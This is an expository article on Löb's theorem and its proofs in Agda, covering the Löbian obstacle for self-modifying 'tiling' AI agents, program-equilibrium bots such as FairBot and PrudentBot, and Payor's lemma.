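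A reader replied that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already done this. Critch answered that their proof still uses the self-referring sentence, which is correct, since H is the type that Quine provides. But the draft comes closer to the request than this answer suggests, because f receives the code of the entire program Löb f. The program can't contain that code literally, because a quotation ⌜t⌝ has t as a part, so a tree that contained its own quotation would be infinite. Instead, Löb f contains the quotation of h and computes its own code from that.

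The main objection in the discussion was that the proposal assumes what it sets out to prove. Suppose an operation took f of type □C → C and returned a proof p that applies f to p's own code. The type of this operation is Löb's rule, so a proof that relied on it would be short but circular. Critch expected a successful version to need much the same machinery as the usual proof, and to be harder and less efficient, but thought it would still help readers such as lawyers. *Open technical problem* adds that one can use Löb's theorem to construct self-referring proofs of this kind. The difficulty is to prove Löb's theorem itself this way without using the self-referring sentence.

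The objection is right about operations that form proofs, including the constructor Löb in the twelve-line language, but the version in that language claims only that the rule is safe to add. Quine forms types, and a type need not have any members. When X is ⊥, for instance, H has none, since a program h of type H would give fromH h ⌜h⌝, a proof of a contradiction. The conversions alone don't produce a member of H, because constructing h also requires f, quotation and quoted application.

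One could press the objection further, since Quine finds a fixed point among types much as Löb's rule finds one among proofs. A diagonal argument usually needs a collection of objects that can name every function acting on them. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) describes how Löb's theorem meets this requirement by using diagonalisation twice, with the diagonal lemma constructing the naming that the second diagonal argument needs. In the draft, toH provides the naming by giving every function from □H to X a counterpart in H. The argument would still be circular if making H required Löb's theorem, but the third construction avoids this by making H from a template and repr.

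Critch's *Löb’s Lemma* takes a more modest approach to making the theorem easier. It shows that if Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p, then □Ψ is equivalent to □p. The proof doesn't use the premise □p → p, and Löb's theorem follows from the lemma in six lines. In the draft's terms, the half of the lemma that the theorem needs is the program g, which doesn't mention f. Ψ still refers to itself, though, and nobody seems to have published the kind of proof Critch originally asked for.

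## The link to MIRI's work on agents that reason about themselves

MIRI's research on agents is the background to *Löb's Theorem*, not its subject. Fallenstein was already working on self-reference with MIRI in 2013, and the project began at a MIRI workshop. But the draft discusses only one application to agents, the prisoner's dilemma, in a section labeled a digression. It doesn't discuss AI systems that modify themselves, although its result about interpreters is directly relevant to them.

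### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a draft about AI systems that build new versions of themselves. The post announcing it, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

Fallenstein explained the difficulty with a toy model in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Suppose that an AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to a good outcome. It is considering whether to replace itself with a new version that follows the same rule. Write G(b) for "action b leads to a good outcome". The AI would like to reason as follows:

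1. If the new version does b, it has proved G(b).
2. If it has proved G(b), then G(b) is true.
3. So whatever the new version does leads to a good outcome.

The first step follows from the new version's code. The second is □G(b) → G(b), which the AI needs for every action b the new version might take. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove to be good. It could check every action in advance, but then there would be little point in building a cleverer successor. Adding the second step as an axiom about the AI's own proofs would be worse, because the AI could then prove that every action is good, including harmful ones.

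In the language of types, blanket trust of this kind is a self-interpreter, since it has type □X → X for every X. The one-line Agda proof that there are no self-interpreters therefore also shows that an agent reasoning in that language cannot have blanket trust in its own proofs. The agent needs to trust only proofs of statements like G(b), but Löb's rule applies to each X separately, so the agent can have even this narrower trust only where it can already prove G(b).

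### Two ways round it, and a third

The simplest way around the obstacle is for an agent to trust only systems weaker than its own. We can build a sequence of formal systems from T₀, where each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ every statement of the form "if Tₙ proves X, then X". An agent that uses T₅ can then approve a successor that uses T₄, much as a language can contain an interpreter for a smaller language. But each generation reasons in a weaker system than the last, and an agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor this way.

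Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the logic instead. Here □A means an agent knows or believes A, and the condition □A → □□A becomes "positive introspection": an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief meet all three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem holds in them for any agent that can form self-referring sentences. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□A → A). Together with Löb's theorem, this means the agent knows everything. The logics of belief assume only that an agent's beliefs are consistent, but that also leads to a contradiction, as it does for a theory that proves its own consistency.

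Something has to go. Ahrenbach thinks that humans and advanced AI systems can certainly reason about self-referring sentences, treats the first two conditions as fixed, and isn't prepared to deny that knowledge must be true. That leaves positive introspection. Dropping it can save a logic of belief, but for knowledge it isn't enough, by an argument that the logician Richard Montague published in 1963. The argument is short in the notation of the Agda proofs. Let H be equivalent to □H → ⊥, and let `eval` have type □A → A for every A:

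```
h = toH (λu. fromH (eval u) u)      h : H
fromH h ⌜h⌝                         : ⊥
```

Here u is code for a proof of H. Running it with `eval` gives a proof of H, which `fromH` turns into a function from □H to ⊥. The last line applies that function to u, which proves a contradiction without using `repr`, the program that corresponds to positive introspection. A logic of knowledge therefore has to restrict self-reference, the truth of knowledge or the first condition, even if Löb's theorem fails in it. An agent that relies on proofs in arithmetic has even fewer options, because □A → □□A is a theorem about provability there, so a designer can't leave it out.

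In a more recent approach, agents don't need a proof to act. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility, and credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. The aim is to show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

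Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. They assume that the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it. The proof is easy because an agent that plans everything in a single step never has to trust a later version of itself.

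The second theorem is about a more realistic agent, which chooses one action at a time. It also assumes that the agent won't get stuck in a policy that no single change of action would improve, even though a better one exists. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it more or less supposes that the agent considers its own decisions good. They then try other assumptions, and describe all their results as sketches. So probability removes the obstacle in its original form, but leaves open why an agent should trust its own later decisions.

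### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, Löb's theorem helps the agents. Two suspects each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). In the version that Gross and colleagues use, each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both inform. If only one informs, that suspect goes free and the other gets three years. Informing shortens a suspect's own sentence by a year whatever the other does. Two suspects who reason this way therefore each spend two years in prison instead of one.

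*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) considers programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, but two such programs defect against each other if their code differs in any detail. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

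FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

FairBot cooperates when it plays against a copy of itself. Let P be this statement. If P is provable, FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and P is true. This argument uses only FairBot's code, so PA can carry it out and prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, so both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

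Two FairBots cooperate, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. By the same argument, two copies of the reverse program, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates, both defect. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here because FairBot's code makes P true whenever P is provable. A tiling agent, by contrast, needs □X → X as a general guarantee that its proofs are reliable.

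The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. By their definitions, □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true. Löb's theorem then gives "A and B". The programs may be in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if the systems have enough in common.

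FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect against it without losing anything. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The stronger system is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to cooperate with FairBot, because showing that FairBot defects against a program that always defects requires showing that PA doesn't prove that this program cooperates. PA can't show this without proving its own consistency.

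*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument for FairBot to show that neither of two players running FairBot can gain by switching to another program.

### FairBot in Agda

Gross and colleagues formalise this game in a larger language with the Quine constructor. A bot takes the code of two bots, its own and its opponent's, and returns a type that has a member exactly when the bot cooperates. So the type of bots has to satisfy

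```
Bot ≅ □Bot → □Bot → Type
```

where ≅ means that one can convert between the two sides. Bot appears on both sides, and Quine provides the self-reference.

A bot that always defects returns ⊥ and one that always cooperates returns ⊤. FairBot builds code for the statement that its opponent cooperates with it and puts □ in front. This requires passing the opponent's program its own code, which FairBot does with the same combination of quoted application and repr as the program g in the derivation of Löb's theorem. Since bots return propositions instead of moves, they can't play the game. Gross and colleagues note that an executable bot could search for proofs up to some bound, but leave this out.

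They also leave the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself as an exercise. The difficulty is probably again that the language lacks rules of computation. When FairBot plays itself, it returns a type □t, where t is an expression that evaluates to □t. This makes □t a form of Henkin's sentence, which Löb's theorem should prove. But t is not literally the code of □t, so the language needs a way to convert one into the other before the theorem applies.

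Appendix C gives a proof in a simpler language, where types don't depend on values and Löb's theorem is one of the constructors. The proof starts from a program a of type □A → B and a program b of type □B → A, and produces a pair of an A and a B. To get the A, repr takes □A to □□A, the quotation of a takes □□A to □B, and b takes □B to A. Together they form a program of type □A → A, which Löb's rule turns into a program of type A. Exchanging the roles of a and b gives the B in the same way. Barasz and colleagues don't need repr because they apply Löb's theorem once, to "A and B".

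This language is too simple to have a type of bots. Agda checks a statement about any two propositions that stand in this relation, and the reader has to supply the fact that FairBots satisfy the relation. The appendix also doesn't depend on the draft's main achievement, deriving Löb's theorem from a quine.

### Bounded proofs and Payor's lemma

FairBot as defined so far is not a program one could run, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues suggest a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length, and say that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. This requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch gave one in 2016, in a paper that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019, and used it to show that bounded agents can cooperate without identical code.

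In 2023, Critch described a way to get cooperation without the theorem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* relies on a lemma by James Payor: if a system proves □(□X → X) → X, then it proves X. As a program, the proof takes two lines. Let f have type □(□X → X) → X:

```
p = λu. f (⌜λx. λv. x⌝ · u)      p : □X → X
f ⌜p⌝                            : X
```

The quoted function takes an X and returns a function that ignores its argument and gives back that X. Applying it to u, which is code for an X, gives code for a program of type □X → X, and f turns this code into an X. So p has type □X → X, and applying f to the quotation of p gives the required X. The construction uses neither a Löb sentence nor repr.

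The lemma has a stronger premise than Löb's theorem, so it is not a new proof of the theorem. The program p shows that the lemma's premise implies □X → X, the premise of Löb's theorem. FairBot's definition provides only the weaker premise, so Critch uses different agents. Let E be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that E follows from E's provability. The agents' definitions then give □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma they all cooperate. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this kind of proof, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. Since the lemma uses only the first two derivability conditions, this form of cooperation would still work in a logic without positive introspection, where the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails.

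### Does the obstacle matter for practical AI?

Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that no realistic AI would prove that its actions lead to good outcomes, because it would be uncertain about too many things, but still gave two reasons for studying the obstacle. One was that Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, and similar arguments apply to simple forms of probabilistic reasoning. The other was that an AI that rewrites itself billions of times will keep its goals only if the chance of error at each step is tiny. Formal proof is the only known way to become that confident about something one can't test many times.

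Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, thought logic was the wrong tool. He would have started with martingales, which come from probability theory and can bound the risk of failure over a very long run even if every step involves some chance. Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but argued that most steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments couldn't provide it, because the question is how a system will behave once it is far more capable than anything available for testing.

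Steinhardt also objected that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and that software engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for all programs. He suggested that an AI could choose successors that are easy to analyse, and accept a change only if it comes with a proof of safety. Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from this last proposal. Anyone who concludes that such an AI is safe reasons that its changes are safe because the AI has proved them safe. The AI has to reason in the same way about its successors, whose designs it can't foresee, but Löb's theorem blocks this step.

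This is a good answer to the point about program analysis, which mostly concerns programs that the analyst can examine in detail. It is less convincing against the comparison with people, because there Fallenstein's case depends on the claim that ordinary reasoning could never be reliable enough for billions of changes, which neither side could test. Armstrong's observation also weakens Fallenstein's first reason, since it means that Löb's theorem itself doesn't apply to probabilistic agents.

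Later supporters of the research make a narrower claim. *the loebian obstacle and why you should care* considers AI systems that simulate agents, which may simulate further agents. It expresses doubt that anyone can formally guarantee the safety of the whole chain without overcoming the obstacle, but leaves open whether an informal guarantee would be enough. Demski and colleagues, who still consider the underlying problem important for AI safety, write that theorems about tiling are still far from offering significant practical advice.
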